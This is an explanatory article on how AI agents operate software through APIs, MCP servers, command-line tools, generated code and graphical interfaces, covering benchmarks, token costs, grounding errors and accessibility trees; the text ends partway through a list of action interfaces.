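# How AI agents operate software: APIs, graphical interfaces and natural-language layers, and when an agent must bypass the GUI

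## What lies between an agent and a program

An AI agent that operates software is a language model run in a loop. It observes the software, chooses an action, and reads the result before choosing again. The model on its own takes in text and images and produces text, so other software must carry out each action, such as adding an entry to a calendar. There is usually more than one way to do this. The agent may use an *application programming interface* (API), a documented set of operations that other programs can call. It may type commands at a *command-line interface* (CLI). Or it may use the *graphical user interface* (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that developers make for people.

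Software that presses buttons on a person's behalf is much older than language models. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) traces it back to macro systems that replayed recorded commands exactly. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) covers scripting tools such as AppleScript and Selenium, then robotic process automation (RPA), the business platforms from UiPath, Automation Anywhere and others that copy a clerk's steps across several applications. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that such scripts needed frequent manual repair as layouts and workflows changed. A language model can instead work out the steps each time from the request and what is on the screen.

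### One meeting, several routes

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), by much the same Microsoft team, illustrates the choice between an API and a GUI with the small task of adding a one-hour meeting called "LLM Agent" to Google Calendar for 4:00 pm on March 8.

Creating a calendar event through the API takes a single call. Google's *Create events* describes the operation, events.insert(), which needs a calendar's identifier and the event's details, of which only the start and end times are required. The model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, runs its actions and manages its context (the material the model has to read). It sends the request to Google and passes back the reply, a record of the new event with a link to it. Before the call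 can work, the user must grant the application permission to edit the calendar, and the account must have write access to it.

The call also has to be exact where a person would be vague. "Four o'clock" is not enough, because Google's *Events*, the reference for the full event record, requires either an offset from universal time or a named time zone. In California, the correct offset is minus eight hours on the afternoon of March 7, 2026, and minus seven a day later, because the clocks change in between.

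The command-line route looks different and ends in the same place. Google released an open-source command-line tool for its office services in early March 2026, according to heise online's *Control Gmail, Docs and Calendar via Terminal* (2026), and with it an agent can book the meeting in one command:

```
gws calendar +insert --summary "LLM Agent" \
  --start 2026-03-08T16:00:00-07:00 --end 2026-03-08T17:00:00-07:00
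```

The command's reference page, *calendar insert*, describes it as a simpler way to reach events.insert. The tool as a whole likewise packages Google's existing APIs, though it is "not an officially supported Google product", according to Ars Technica's *Google's new command line tool can plug OpenClaw into your Workspace data* (2026). A short script can make the same call and repeat it for forty meetings. Agents often learn such commands from a *skill*, a package of instructions for operating a particular program. *Programmatic access* includes APIs, commands, scripts, and the direct reading and writing of files and data.

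An agent that has to use the calendar's on-screen form can still do so without looking at screenshots. Most programs with a GUI supply an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of the elements on the screen, so that screen readers can describe them to blind users. It gives each element's role (a button, a text box), state and current value. Some harnesses simplify this list before passing it to the model. AgentOccam, one of the web agents that *Web$hell* (2026) describes, uses a simplified tree in which every usable element has an identifier, so the model can click element 12 without knowing its position on the screen. This approach depends on developers having labelled the elements properly, and often they haven't. Bigham cites surveys that found at least one labelling error on more than 90% of iOS screens, Android screens and web pages. A single error may not affect the Save button, but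 many of those pages had dozens.

The last route is the screen itself. The harness takes a screenshot, the model decides where to click or what to type, and the harness passes that input on. Bigham's toolkit uses under $30 of parts to capture a computer's video output and plug into it as an ordinary mouse and keyboard. An instruction to it consists of the word "click" and two coordinates, say 121 and 2145. The model has to supply all knowledge of calendars, forms and buttons, and it must find the exact spot on the screen that matches what it intends to act on, a problem known as *grounding*. To book the meeting, it finds March 8, opens the form, fills in the title and both times, and presses Save, usually with a new screenshot after each action. Zhang and colleagues consider this slower and more error-prone than a call, but it works on nearly any program that has a GUI, whether or not the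 maker has published an API. A harness can also combine the two views of the screen, and *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) gives its phone agents both a screenshot and the tree.

A person can also type "book me an hour at four on the 8th" to an assistant, but the assistant must still use one of the routes above to reach the calendar. Calendly is a service through which people book time in one another's calendars. Its developer guide, *Schedule Events with AI Agents*, describes how an assistant can collect the details in conversation and then book through the API. Another assistant could handle the same request by clicking through the graphical interface.

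An agent that can use both the screen and programmatic access within one task is a *hybrid agent*. At each step, the hybrid agent in *Beyond Browsing* (2024) can ask the person a question, run Python code that may call an API, or act in the browser. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) does something similar for a whole desktop. It sends clicks and drags through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software tools, while a command-line role inspects files and runs scripts on the same machine.

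### An interface is a selection

All of these routes give access to the same *program state*, the data that a program holds in files, databases, memory or the structure of a web page, whether or not it appears on the screen. Google's event record for a single meeting can hold dozens of fields. Anyone would recognise the title, time and guests, but fewer people would know what to do with the sequence number or the two separate identifiers. Google's reference advises that the conference ID "should not be displayed to users". Other applications can attach up to 300 entries of their own to an event, which Google's *Extended properties* describes as "hidden key-value pairs".

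The designers of each interface decided which of these data it would show, which operations it would offer, and for whom. These decisions differ even between closely related interfaces. For example, events.insert() accepts a meeting without a title, but the gws command requires one. The API is also incomplete, because a Google calendar can hold events of a type that comes from Gmail, which a program cannot create through the API.

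Calendly's history shows how much such a decision can depend on business considerations. In December 2023, tecoad (2023), a developer building an AI agent for a customer, asked on the company's forum why the API offered no way to make a booking (*Why there is no schedule event endpoint?*). A staff member answered that programs could cancel and reschedule meetings but not create them, and that the company had no plans to change this because it had designed Calendly around its own booking pages. tecoad replied that the booking page must be using an API that wasn't open to others. This is an outsider's inference, but a sound one, since a page in a browser has to send the booking to the company's servers somehow. Calendly did later let other programs make bookings, and *Scheduling API now available* lists AI assistants first among the API's uses. Access is still limited, since developers need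 a paid plan and a user on the free plan gets an error.

Neither an API nor a graphical interface reliably offers everything the other does. Google's API gives access to event data that the calendar doesn't display, while Calendly's page in 2023 could do the one thing its API could not. Web pages commonly seem to offer actions that their APIs lack. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) describes the range of actions in web APIs as far narrower than on the pages themselves. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *GUI vs. CLI* that interfaces differ both in how they are operated and in how they represent what the application can do. The agent has only that representation to work with.

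### How the layers fit together

Some software is built as a stack, with the database at the bottom, the API above it, the GUI above that and natural language on top. Many programmers aim instead for a design in which the GUI and the API sit side by side, each translating its own kind of input for the same core code. *Hexagonal Architecture for Programmers*, by the software designer Cockburn, describes this design as letting an application "equally be driven by users, programs, automated test or batch scripts". A booking then has the same consequences whether it arrives through the GUI or the API. Calendly's reference for its booking operation, *Create Event Invitee (Scheduling API)*, states that notifications, invitations and follow-up workflows "run as if booked via the Calendly UI". With Google's API, the caller chooses which guests, if any, receive an email about a new event by setting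 an option called sendUpdates.

An API can also be built on top of a graphical interface. Zhang and colleagues describe vendors who take an accounting program that has only dialog boxes and wrap it in a function such as GenerateReport(startDate, endDate). A developer sees a simple API, but underneath it software is still working through the dialogs, which may change.

*Bypassing the GUI* means reaching a program's data or functions programmatically instead of through its visible controls. An agent can do this by calling events.insert() or by writing a row directly into a calendar's database file. The call goes through the calendar's own code, which checks permissions and whether the event is valid. Editing the file skips that code, so it may leave an event that looks right but whose guests were never notified.

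### The agent loop

Whatever the route, the agent goes round the same five steps.

1. The harness assembles what the model will read: the person's request, the actions available, the latest observation (a screenshot, a tree or some text) and the history so far.
2. The model chooses one action and writes it as a tool call.
3. The harness runs the call, or refuses it if the rules forbid it.
4. The harness collects the result, which may be a record, an error message or a new screenshot.
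5. The model reads the result, then either goes round again or stops and reports.

The calendar meeting needs one or two rounds through the API and perhaps ten through screenshots. Longer jobs need far more. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of office and creative workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, one leading model made 318 tool calls per task on average.

The fourth step is easy to misread. When Bigham's device returns "success" for a click, it means only that the device has sent the click on. The model has to determine from the next screenshot whether the click hit the Save button and whether saving worked. An API reply is better evidence because it describes the event that now exists, but it can also mislead. If an agent requests a video conference for the event, Google's first reply may list the conference as pending. The connection can also fail after Google has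 created the event but before the reply arrives, and an agent that simply tries again will then book the meeting twice. Google lets the caller choose the event's identifier in advance, which prevents the duplicate.

### How benchmarks check the work

Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks that combine a starting state, a goal in ordinary language and a check of the final state. Rawles and colleagues built 116 such tasks for Android phones, one of which is nearly the calendar job. Their software resets the phone's clock to the same minute in October 2023 and fills in a random date, title and length for the event. After the agent finishes, it runs a test named event_exists(event) on the phone's stored data. The test checks only the result, so the agent may use any method the benchmark permits. Zhou and colleagues use this to compare screen-only and command-line agents on the same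 goals, starting states and checks. A *binary score* is the share of tasks the agent completed in full, and a *partial score* is the average credit when unfinished tasks count in part. In one Android task the agent must write a note and send it by text message, and an agent that only writes the note earns half the credit and no completed task. *OSWorld 2.0* relies heavily on partial credit, with about 27 checkpoints per task, because a binary score treats an agent that did nothing the same as one that missed the last step of a long job. The checks are themselves programs and can be wrong. *MAPLE* (2026) warns that rigid checks sometimes fail an agent that reached the goal by a valid route their designers had not expected.

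Outside a benchmark, nobody has written a check like event_exists() in advance. A person who gives an agent access to a calendar or payroll system has to decide which route the agent should take for each part of the job and how to check that the job was done.

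## Giving an agent programmatic access

Someone who wants an agent to work in a program without using the screen should first look for an existing interface, such as an API, an MCP server or a command line, perhaps with a skill that explains it. An agent that can run code can also write scripts that combine these. If the program offers nothing usable, someone has to build an interface. In either case, the model uses the interface through tool calls.

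### A tool call from start to finish

Suppose that a public library lets agents renew loans. The harness gives the model this invented definition:

```json
{
  "name": "extend_loan",
  "description": "Extend one loan. Fails if another reader has reserved the book.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "loan_id": { "type": "string" },
      "new_due_date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
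    },
    "required": ["loan_id", "new_due_date"]
  }
}
```

The format comes from *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that covers tool calls. The last part of the definition is the *schema*, which lists the arguments, their types and which are required. The model receives no information about the library's software beyond this definition.

On January 8, 2027, a reader asks to keep "the Austen" until the end of the month. An earlier call has already listed the reader's loans, and *Persuasion* is number L-2207. The model writes:

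```json
{ "name": "extend_loan",
  "arguments": { "loan_id": "L-2207", "new_due_date": "31 January" } }
```

The harness sends this to the library's server, which checks the arguments before it runs anything. The date is in the wrong format, so the server returns an error:

```json
{ "content": [{ "type": "text",
    "text": "new_due_date must look like 2027-01-31." }],
  "isError": true }
```

The model reads the message and rewrites the call with the corrected date. This time the server runs the renewal and returns the loan's updated record. If another reader had reserved the book, the server would have refused the corrected call too, and the agent could only have told the borrower that the renewal was refused.

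MCP distinguishes these *tool errors* from *protocol errors*, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Harnesses should pass tool errors to the model, which can often fix the problem and try again. They may pass on protocol errors too, but models recover from those less often. The documentation for MCP's TypeScript developer kit advises programmers to state the fix in tool error messages. In the library example, the model would not have known what to change from a message that read only "invalid input".

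Validation can't catch every error. If the reader also has *Emma* on loan and the model selects it by mistake, the call passes every check and the server renews the wrong book. If the reply includes the title, the model or someone who reads the log later may detect the error.

### Using the API a program already has

To use an API directly, an agent needs credentials and documentation. The account's owner issues the credentials, usually a key or token, and should limit them to what the job requires. Access to the documentation helps even though models have already read much of it in training. Smithery, which runs a registry of MCP servers, tested agents on GitHub, the project tracker Linear and Singapore's bus information service, varying only what the agents could see of each API. According to Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI* (2026), agents with the bare API succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared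 with 75.8% for those that also had its specification.

An API suits exact, repetitive work, and most of its failures are easy to see. The server rejects the request with a status code, such as 401 for missing credentials or 403 for a lack of permission, and usually includes an error message. Incomplete answers are harder to spot. Many APIs return long lists one page at a time, so an agent that adds up only the first 100 of 340 invoices will report a believable but wrong total without receiving an error.

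### Connecting through an MCP server

Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connection for every pair of agent and program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) launched in November 2024, lets them write one server per program. Any harness that supports the protocol can request the server's list of tools and call them. When the maintainers released the current version in July 2026, they reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that their main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month.

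Someone must first write a server for the program, and the user must connect to it and log in. The maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. This setup gives the program's owner fine control, because a server can offer different tools to different users. For example, it can withhold a tool for deleting records from an agent working for someone with read-only access.

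The July version also removed sessions, so each request is independent. If a task builds something up over several calls, such as a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier that the model must include in each later call. A server can also stop partway through a call to request a missing detail or a confirmation, and the harness then sends the call again with the answer. Supabase, a database hosting company, plans to use this to confirm the price of a new project before creating it, and to get confirmation before running a query that would delete data. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

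A remote server may fail to respond. In a test by Scalekit, which sells authorization software, 7 of 25 MCP runs failed because the connection to GitHub's server timed out, while all 25 runs with GitHub's command-line tool succeeded. Scalekit attributes the difference to the command-line tool running locally, but that tool also has to contact GitHub, through the ordinary API. The result therefore reflects one server's reliability at the time more than it reflects the protocol.

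### The cost of a long tool list

Most harnesses load every tool's definition into the model's context before work begins. The model reads these definitions as *tokens*, the word fragments that providers charge for. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that the definitions for a typical set of five servers, including GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens. When Scalekit asked agents what programming language a repository used, the agent with the command line needed 1,365 tokens and the one with MCP needed 44,026. Nearly all of the MCP agent's tokens went to 43 tool definitions, of which it used one or two.

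Long tool lists also lead to worse choices. Anthropic reports that Claude becomes significantly less accurate at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. Overlapping tools make the choice harder. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a team of agents that could handle a GitHub task through a terminal, a web browser or an MCP server. The agent in charge had to choose among them each time, and the routes could interfere with one another.

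One remedy is to give the model a search tool instead of loading every tool definition at the start. The model searches the names and descriptions, and the harness loads the three to five best matches. Anthropic says this typically cuts the tokens used for definitions by over 85%. In Smithery's test with 826 GitHub tools, a Claude model that searched for its tools completed every task, according to Nordic APIs. Search makes the descriptions more important, because the model may never find a tool described in unexpected words.

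### Command lines and skills

With a command line, an agent can look up commands as it needs them. *PUDA* (2026), a system that lets agents run laboratory machines, has the agent list the available commands, check what one requires, run it, and use the output or error to correct the next attempt. PUDA can also validate an experimental protocol before running it, which is especially important with laboratory equipment.

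To use a program's command-line tool, an agent needs a terminal, and somebody has to install the tool and log in. Models can often use popular tools without extra instructions because their training data contains many examples of people using them. For other programs, or for a company's own procedures, a skill supplies what the help text leaves out. In the format Anthropic published in October 2025, a skill is a folder with a main file called SKILL.md, and it can also hold scripts and other resources. A library's skill might tell the agent to check whether anyone has reserved a book before offering to renew it.

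When a command fails, it normally returns an error code and a message. The agent can still misread the output of a successful command, since many tools print loosely formatted text meant for people, so tools designed for agents often offer structured output as well. Nordic APIs considers authorization the main weakness of command-line access. Commands run with the logged-in user's permissions, so an agent asked to read one file may also be able to delete all the others.

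### The argument over MCP and the command line

Since at least 2025, programmers have argued about whether agents should use MCP servers or command-line tools. Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, complained that many MCP servers flood the model's context and that "a lot of MCPs could have been CLI invocations". GitHub's server, for example, duplicates functions that GitHub's command-line tool already had. Three months later, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP at all with coding agents.

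Later tests have had mixed results. Smithery, which has a commercial interest in MCP, found that agents using it succeeded on 91.7% of GitHub tasks, against 83.3% with a command line, and used about a third as many tokens. Nordic APIs also describes a test by Port of Context in which a simple task took 3,001 tokens with a command line and 19,172 with MCP, but the full set of 12 tasks took 711,555 tokens with the command line and 506,970 with MCP. This would make sense if the MCP tool list uses about the same number of tokens however long the task is, while an agent on the command line uses more each time it looks up a command or corrects a mistake. The command line would then use fewer tokens on short tasks, but may not on longer ones.

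The best-controlled comparison comes from Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs. CLI*. They generated the commands directly from the MCP tools, so that both routes led to the same operations, and set 50 office tasks that usually took 50 to 100 tool calls each. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive to the route. On tasks that required searching through thousands of records it succeeded 17.7% of the time with the command line and 8.5% with MCP, but on lighter, more targeted tasks MCP led by 11.8% to 7.3%. Two newer models, since superseded, did about equally well either way, although their costs differed:

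| Model | Route | Turns per run | Median time | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | MCP | 16.0 | 423 s | $2.84 | $18.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Command line | 42.2 | 597 s | $3.52 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | MCP | 22.0 | 223 s | $3.51 | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Command line | 45.2 | 267 s | $2.11 | $12.80 |

The command line took longer with both models, but it was cheaper with GPT-5.5. Hou and colleagues attribute the cost difference to the harnesses. Opus's harness saves large MCP results to files, while GPT-5.5's sends them to the model again with every later call.

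The costs also imply that the models solved only about one run in six or seven, whichever route they used. The remaining failures mostly came from incomplete searches and poor reasoning, which a different interface wouldn't fix. For a strong model, it seems reasonable to choose between MCP and the command line based on cost, permissions and which interfaces already exist. Giving the agent both and letting it choose didn't work well in this test, because the models almost always used MCP.

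### Letting the agent write code

An agent that makes one call at a time has to go round its loop for every call. If it can write a program that makes the calls, one action can cover many of them. To renew all of a reader's loans at the invented library, it might write:

```python
refused = []
for loan in list_loans(reader="R-118"):
    result = extend_loan(loan["id"], "2027-01-31")
    if result["isError"]:
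        refused.append(loan["title"])
print(refused)
```

With 40 loans, the separate calls would put 40 results into the model's context. Here the computer runs the loop, and the model reads only the titles the library refused to renew.

Wang, Chen and colleagues made an influential early case for this approach, which they called CodeAct, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). They gave 17 models the same tools and had them act in Python, in JSON (the structured format of the examples above) or in text with a fixed format. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, 12 of the models did best with Python. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text, and it needed about two fewer turns on average when using Python. Many of the weaker models solved almost nothing in any format. Python's advantage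 was much smaller when each task needed only a single call, which is consistent with most of the benefit coming from loops and from passing one tool's result to another.

By 2025 models were much better at writing code, and they had many more tools to call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published that November, describes an agent that downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the full transcript passes through the model twice, once when the agent reads it and again when it copies the text into the next call. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying errors. If the agent writes a script instead, the script can move the text without putting it in the model's context. The same method can keep out customers' email addresses and phone numbers.

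The post also gives a widely repeated figure, a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but this illustrates a single example, and Anthropic describes no test behind it. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, which documents a feature that works this way, reports better measurements. Claude's script pauses whenever it calls a tool, the developer's software supplies the result, and the script continues. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, this cut billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn, scores also stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8%. Code helps little when the model has to think about each result before choosing the next call, and starting a script adds overhead.

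Models that are good at coding may use scripts rather than ready-made clicks and typing, even for work on the screen. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents that could test web pages either with those ready-made actions or by writing browser scripts.

This route needs a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where the agent's code can run without reaching the rest of the machine. Setting up and monitoring a sandbox takes work that ordinary tool calls don't require. A crash is easy to notice and often easy to fix, because Python's error message shows which line failed. A script that does the wrong thing without crashing is more dangerous, particularly inside a loop. If the agent has the year wrong, the example above will send the same wrong date for all 40 loans.

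### Building an interface where none exists

Some programs have no API that covers the job, no MCP server and no useful command line. An agent can sometimes help build the missing interface by exploring the GUI or reading the program's source code.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AXIS*, took the first approach with Microsoft Word. Their system built its functions in three stages:

1. One agent worked through tasks from Word's help pages and another made up its own, starting from 347 sample files. The system recorded what they did.
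2. Other agents picked out useful stretches of these recordings and turned them into functions, with placeholders for details such as the number of rows in a table. A "translator" agent then consulted Word's documentation and replaced clicks with API calls where it could.
3. The system checked each function's code for errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist. It then ran the function in Word with various inputs and examined the resulting document.

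The result was a library of 73 functions. On 50 Word tasks, an agent with this library succeeded more often than one that worked mainly through the screen, and took half the time. It made 48 on-screen actions in total, compared with the other agent's 103, and 39 API calls, compared with 9. Word was a favourable choice because the translator could convert clicks into calls to its large, well-documented API. In a program without such an API, the functions would still have to click through menus.

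*CLI-Anything* (2026), a University of Hong Kong project, starts from a program's source code. According to *Deep Dive into CLI-Anything* (2026), the project's real value is in HARNESS.md, a document with instructions for a coding agent on how to analyse a program and write a command-line tool for it. The agent first looks for the program's core engine, its data format and any existing commands. It also maps buttons and menus to the functions they trigger. The undo system is a useful place to look because it often represents each user action as a separate operation.

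The agent then designs commands around the program's own concepts, such as tracks, clips and filters in a video editor. These commands should run the real program, for example LibreOffice or Blender without a window, because a Python imitation might behave differently. Each tool should offer structured output and a dry-run mode that previews a command without carrying it out. In the remaining steps, the agent writes and runs tests, documents the commands and packages them for others to install. CLI-Anything also describes a separate refine command that compares the tool with the full program and adds missing functions. By April 2026 the project also had a package manager, so users could look for a ready-made tool before generating one.

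The tests are limited evidence because the same agent writes both the tests and the commands. A pass shows that the commands do what the agent expected, but the agent may have missed something a user will need. The method also requires the source code, so it can't be used on most commercial software unless the maker runs the process itself.

*Every Software as an Agent* (Xu, 2025) goes further by proposing that the model insert code into the program while it runs. In a small trial with a music player and a text editor, five models each completed between six and eight of ten tasks. Asked to raise the volume slightly, one model failed twice, read the error messages and succeeded on the third attempt. In most failed cases, however, the code ran without errors but didn't do the task, so the agent had no signal to try again. Xu expects developers to build this capability into their own software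 and considers safety its main weakness, because the inserted code can reach nearly everything the program can.

### Interfaces that developers publish for agents

Developers can also declare, inside an app or a web page, which actions an agent may take. WebMCP, which engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed in 2025, lets a web page register some of its functions as tools for an agent in the browser. Because these functions run in the page, they can use the person's logged-in session. An airline's page could offer a flight search as a single call, so the agent wouldn't have to use the date picker.

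Phones have similar systems. App developers use Apple's App Intents, introduced in 2022, to describe actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run. Google's AppFunctions similarly lets Android apps offer functions to assistants. With any of these systems, an agent can call an action only if the app's developer has declared it and the device and assistant both support it, so these conditions are worth checking before planning a job around a particular app.

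### The main limit

An agent using any of these interfaces can do only what the interface's developer exposed. In 2023, even the most capable agent couldn't book a meeting through Calendly's API because the API had no operation for it. Code lets an agent combine existing operations in new ways but doesn't add missing ones.

Gaps in an agent's commands often don't produce an error. Zhou and colleagues tested agents with CLI-Anything's commands, examined 80 failed tasks, and traced 93.8% of them to operations that the commands lacked or that behaved differently from their documentation. Some agents followed the documented steps but produced a file that failed the final check. Others had to supply details that the GUI fills in automatically, such as the default name of a new object, and guessed wrong. It therefore helps to list the operations a job requires before handing it to an agent, try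 each one on a copy of the data, and check the result in the program itself.

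## Giving an agent the screen

When no API, command or tool covers a job, an agent can still do it through the program's windows, as a person would. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, gained this ability on October 1, 2026, in a public preview for macOS and Windows. GitHub's changelog (2026) lists "legacy and GUI-only software" among the uses, meaning programs with no API, command line or MCP connection. Copilot can click, type, scroll and drag, and it asks for approval before it controls an app. On a Mac, the user must also grant it the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions. These match the two sources of information such agents use, the accessibility tree and the screenshot.

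### The screenshot loop

Suppose that an agent has filled in a form and must now press Save, on a desktop 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. One round of the loop might go like this:

1. The harness captures the screen and shrinks the image to 1,280 by 720 pixels, so that the model has less to process.
2. The model interprets the image. The form is complete, but the program hasn't saved it yet.
3. The model chooses an action and a target, in this case a click on the Save button.
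4. It writes the button's position as coordinates, 960 across and 540 down.
5. The harness converts these to the scale of the real desktop, 1,440 and 810, and sends the operating system a mouse movement and a click.
6. The harness waits for the program to respond and takes a new screenshot, which the model examines to see whether the form has closed.

The agent sees nothing between screenshots, so it can miss anything that moves. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* uses a travel site where a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A person would close the pop-up easily. Of the benchmark's tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for agents, and 44% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this gap to tasks that need quick reactions or a careful look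 at the result.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that the loop is the problem and that running it ten times faster wouldn't help much. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is building a separate, faster model to control the mouse and keyboard. Most office software, however, doesn't change while the agent is deciding what to do, so the loop's slowness causes delays more than errors.

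A harness can save time by letting the model send several actions in one round, such as filling in four form fields and pressing Tab between them. The later actions are then chosen from a screenshot taken before the earlier ones ran. This usually works if the form's layout doesn't change, but not if the second field opens a calendar on top of the third.

### Finding the right point

A model can understand a screen correctly and still click in the wrong place. A 20-pixel miss doesn't matter on a wide button, but on a toolbar with 24-pixel icons it can press Delete instead of Archive. The harness will report that it delivered the click in either case. *Misclicks & stuck runs*, a troubleshooting page from the automation software vendor AskUI, advises users to tell the agent to zoom in before it clicks a very small target. Shrinking the screenshot makes the problem worse. In the example above,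 a 24-pixel icon is only 16 pixels wide in the image the model sees.

The model and the harness must also use the same coordinate scale. Some harnesses take pixel positions in the screenshot. Others use a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. The Save button is at about 749, 749 on that grid. If the model writes 960, 540 for a harness that uses the grid, the click lands at 1844, 583 on the desktop, near the right-hand edge and far from the button. High-resolution Mac displays add another scale, because a screenshot can contain more pixels than the system's own coordinates have units. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) calls mixing up these scales a common failure.

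They list other reasons a click might fail. The screenshot may be out of date, two controls may look alike, the wrong window may have keyboard focus, or the program may not respond. A log that contains only coordinates won't show which of these happened.

### Acting on elements instead of points

TACTILE is an open-source tool layer that lets desktop agents work from the accessibility tree where they can. An element's record in the tree might look like this, in simplified form:

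```
[e17] button "Save"
  value:    (none)
  state:    enabled, not focused
  parent:   dialog "New event"
  actions:  press
  frame:    x=1400  y=794  width=80  height=32
```

"Button" is the element's *role* and "Save" is its *name*. An element's *value* is, for example, the text in a text box or the position of a slider. Its *state* includes whether the user can currently press a button or whether a checkbox is ticked. The record also gives the element's place in the hierarchy, the actions it supports and its position on the screen.

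A screenshot leaves out much of this. Liu and colleagues point out that an image can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button. A web page's code also has gaps. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* gives the example of a generic box that the developer has turned into a button with styling and a script. An agent that reads only the page's structure may not recognise the button, while an agent with only the screenshot can see it but not what it will do. Modern agents therefore combine several of these sources. The browser automation tool Playwright can write out the accessibility tree as indented text with roles, names and states. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site*, agents that use Playwright's MCP server receive almost exactly this text.

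Given the record above, the model can have the harness press e17 instead of clicking at (1440, 810). On a Mac, the harness can then trigger the button's press action, AXPress, through the program. The pointer doesn't have to move, and the press still works if the window has shifted by 30 pixels since the last observation. A coordinate click goes to whatever is at that point when it arrives, which might be a notification that has just appeared. Some harnesses let the model choose an element from the tree but then click the middle of its frame, so the element's position matters again.

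The tree also makes it easier to check the result. Liu and colleagues divide each action into four stages: observe, ground, act and verify. After pressing e17, the agent reads the tree again to see whether the "New event" dialog has gone. If an element is missing from the tree or has no useful name, TACTILE uses optical character recognition to look for its text in the image, then clicks the middle of the text. If that fails, the model has to locate the target visually.

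Liu and colleagues tested TACTILE with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a set of Mac tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Codex's success rate rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. It rose by about ten percentage points on tasks where the important controls had good accessibility data, and by between five and six points on the others, where Codex had done much worse without TACTILE. Liu and colleagues also report gains for four agents on a smaller set of 96 tasks, but that comparison is weaker. The TACTILE score used the best result from three settings for each task, including the baseline without TACTILE, so it couldn't have been lower than the baseline score.

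### Stale references and misleading labels

A reference such as e17 works only while the program keeps that element. When an email list refreshes, the program may discard every row and build new ones that look the same. Long lists often contain only the visible rows, so an element can disappear when the agent scrolls. The agent can't reliably find the element again by name, because there may be ten buttons called "Delete", or by position, because the third message becomes the fourth when a new one arrives. The system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks immediately before each action that the original element still exists, and refuses to act if it doesn't. Pressing a similar element could delete the wrong message. Even after pressing the right element, the agent needs to check that the press worked, because the accessibility system may confirm only that it passed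 on the request.

The tree can also be wrong. Web developers can give a button an *ARIA label*, a name that screen readers use in place of the button's visible text. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) reports tests at the web consultancy MERJ in which two buttons had misleading labels and agents were asked to save a document. One agent pressed Cancel first in all 25 of its runs, probably because it relied more on the labels than on the visible text.

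This is first-hand evidence, but MERJ used it to introduce its own method of monitoring agents on websites. It was one of 100 tests that the firm built for the purpose, and Zecchini warns that the results apply to particular versions of the agents. The test shows that an agent can make the same mistake every time, though not how often real pages have labels this bad. If the agent had been choosing at random, a second attempt would have had a good chance of working. Here, somebody would have had to correct the label or make the agent look at the screen. The owner of a real site might not notice the problem, because the agent's visit can look like an ordinary customer's and nobody files a complaint.

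### When to start with the screen

The screen is the natural first choice when a program has no API, or when its API doesn't cover the step the agent needs. This is common with old business software and with portals whose owners have never offered any other access.

The screen is also a good first choice when the result is visual. A script can put a text box on a slide, but someone has to look at the finished slide to see that the last line runs off the bottom. An agent also needs to see the result when it retouches a photograph or checks whether a web page looks right on a phone. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 42% of the tasks require visual or spatial precision, and 28% involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models. To find out whether a website's checkout page works for customers, the agent has to use the page, since a successful API call wouldn't show that it does.

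Even in visual work, an agent can't always verify its result by looking at the screen. In one task, agents read the dimensions of a support bracket from an engineering drawing and built it in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. The brackets looked plausible, but their geometry was wrong. For this kind of job, an agent needs the screen to judge the shape and measurements to check it.

### How the action format changes the result

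Two harnesses can show a model the same screen and still get very different work out of it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, measured this with 55 tasks from the original OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop jobs. They ran eight models on every task with 126 versions of a harness. The versions differed in the size and number of the screenshots, in how much of the earlier work the model could read, in the syntax of its replies, and in the *action interface*, the set of actions it could request. There were three action interfaces:

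- separate tools such as click and drag, with positions in screenshot pixels
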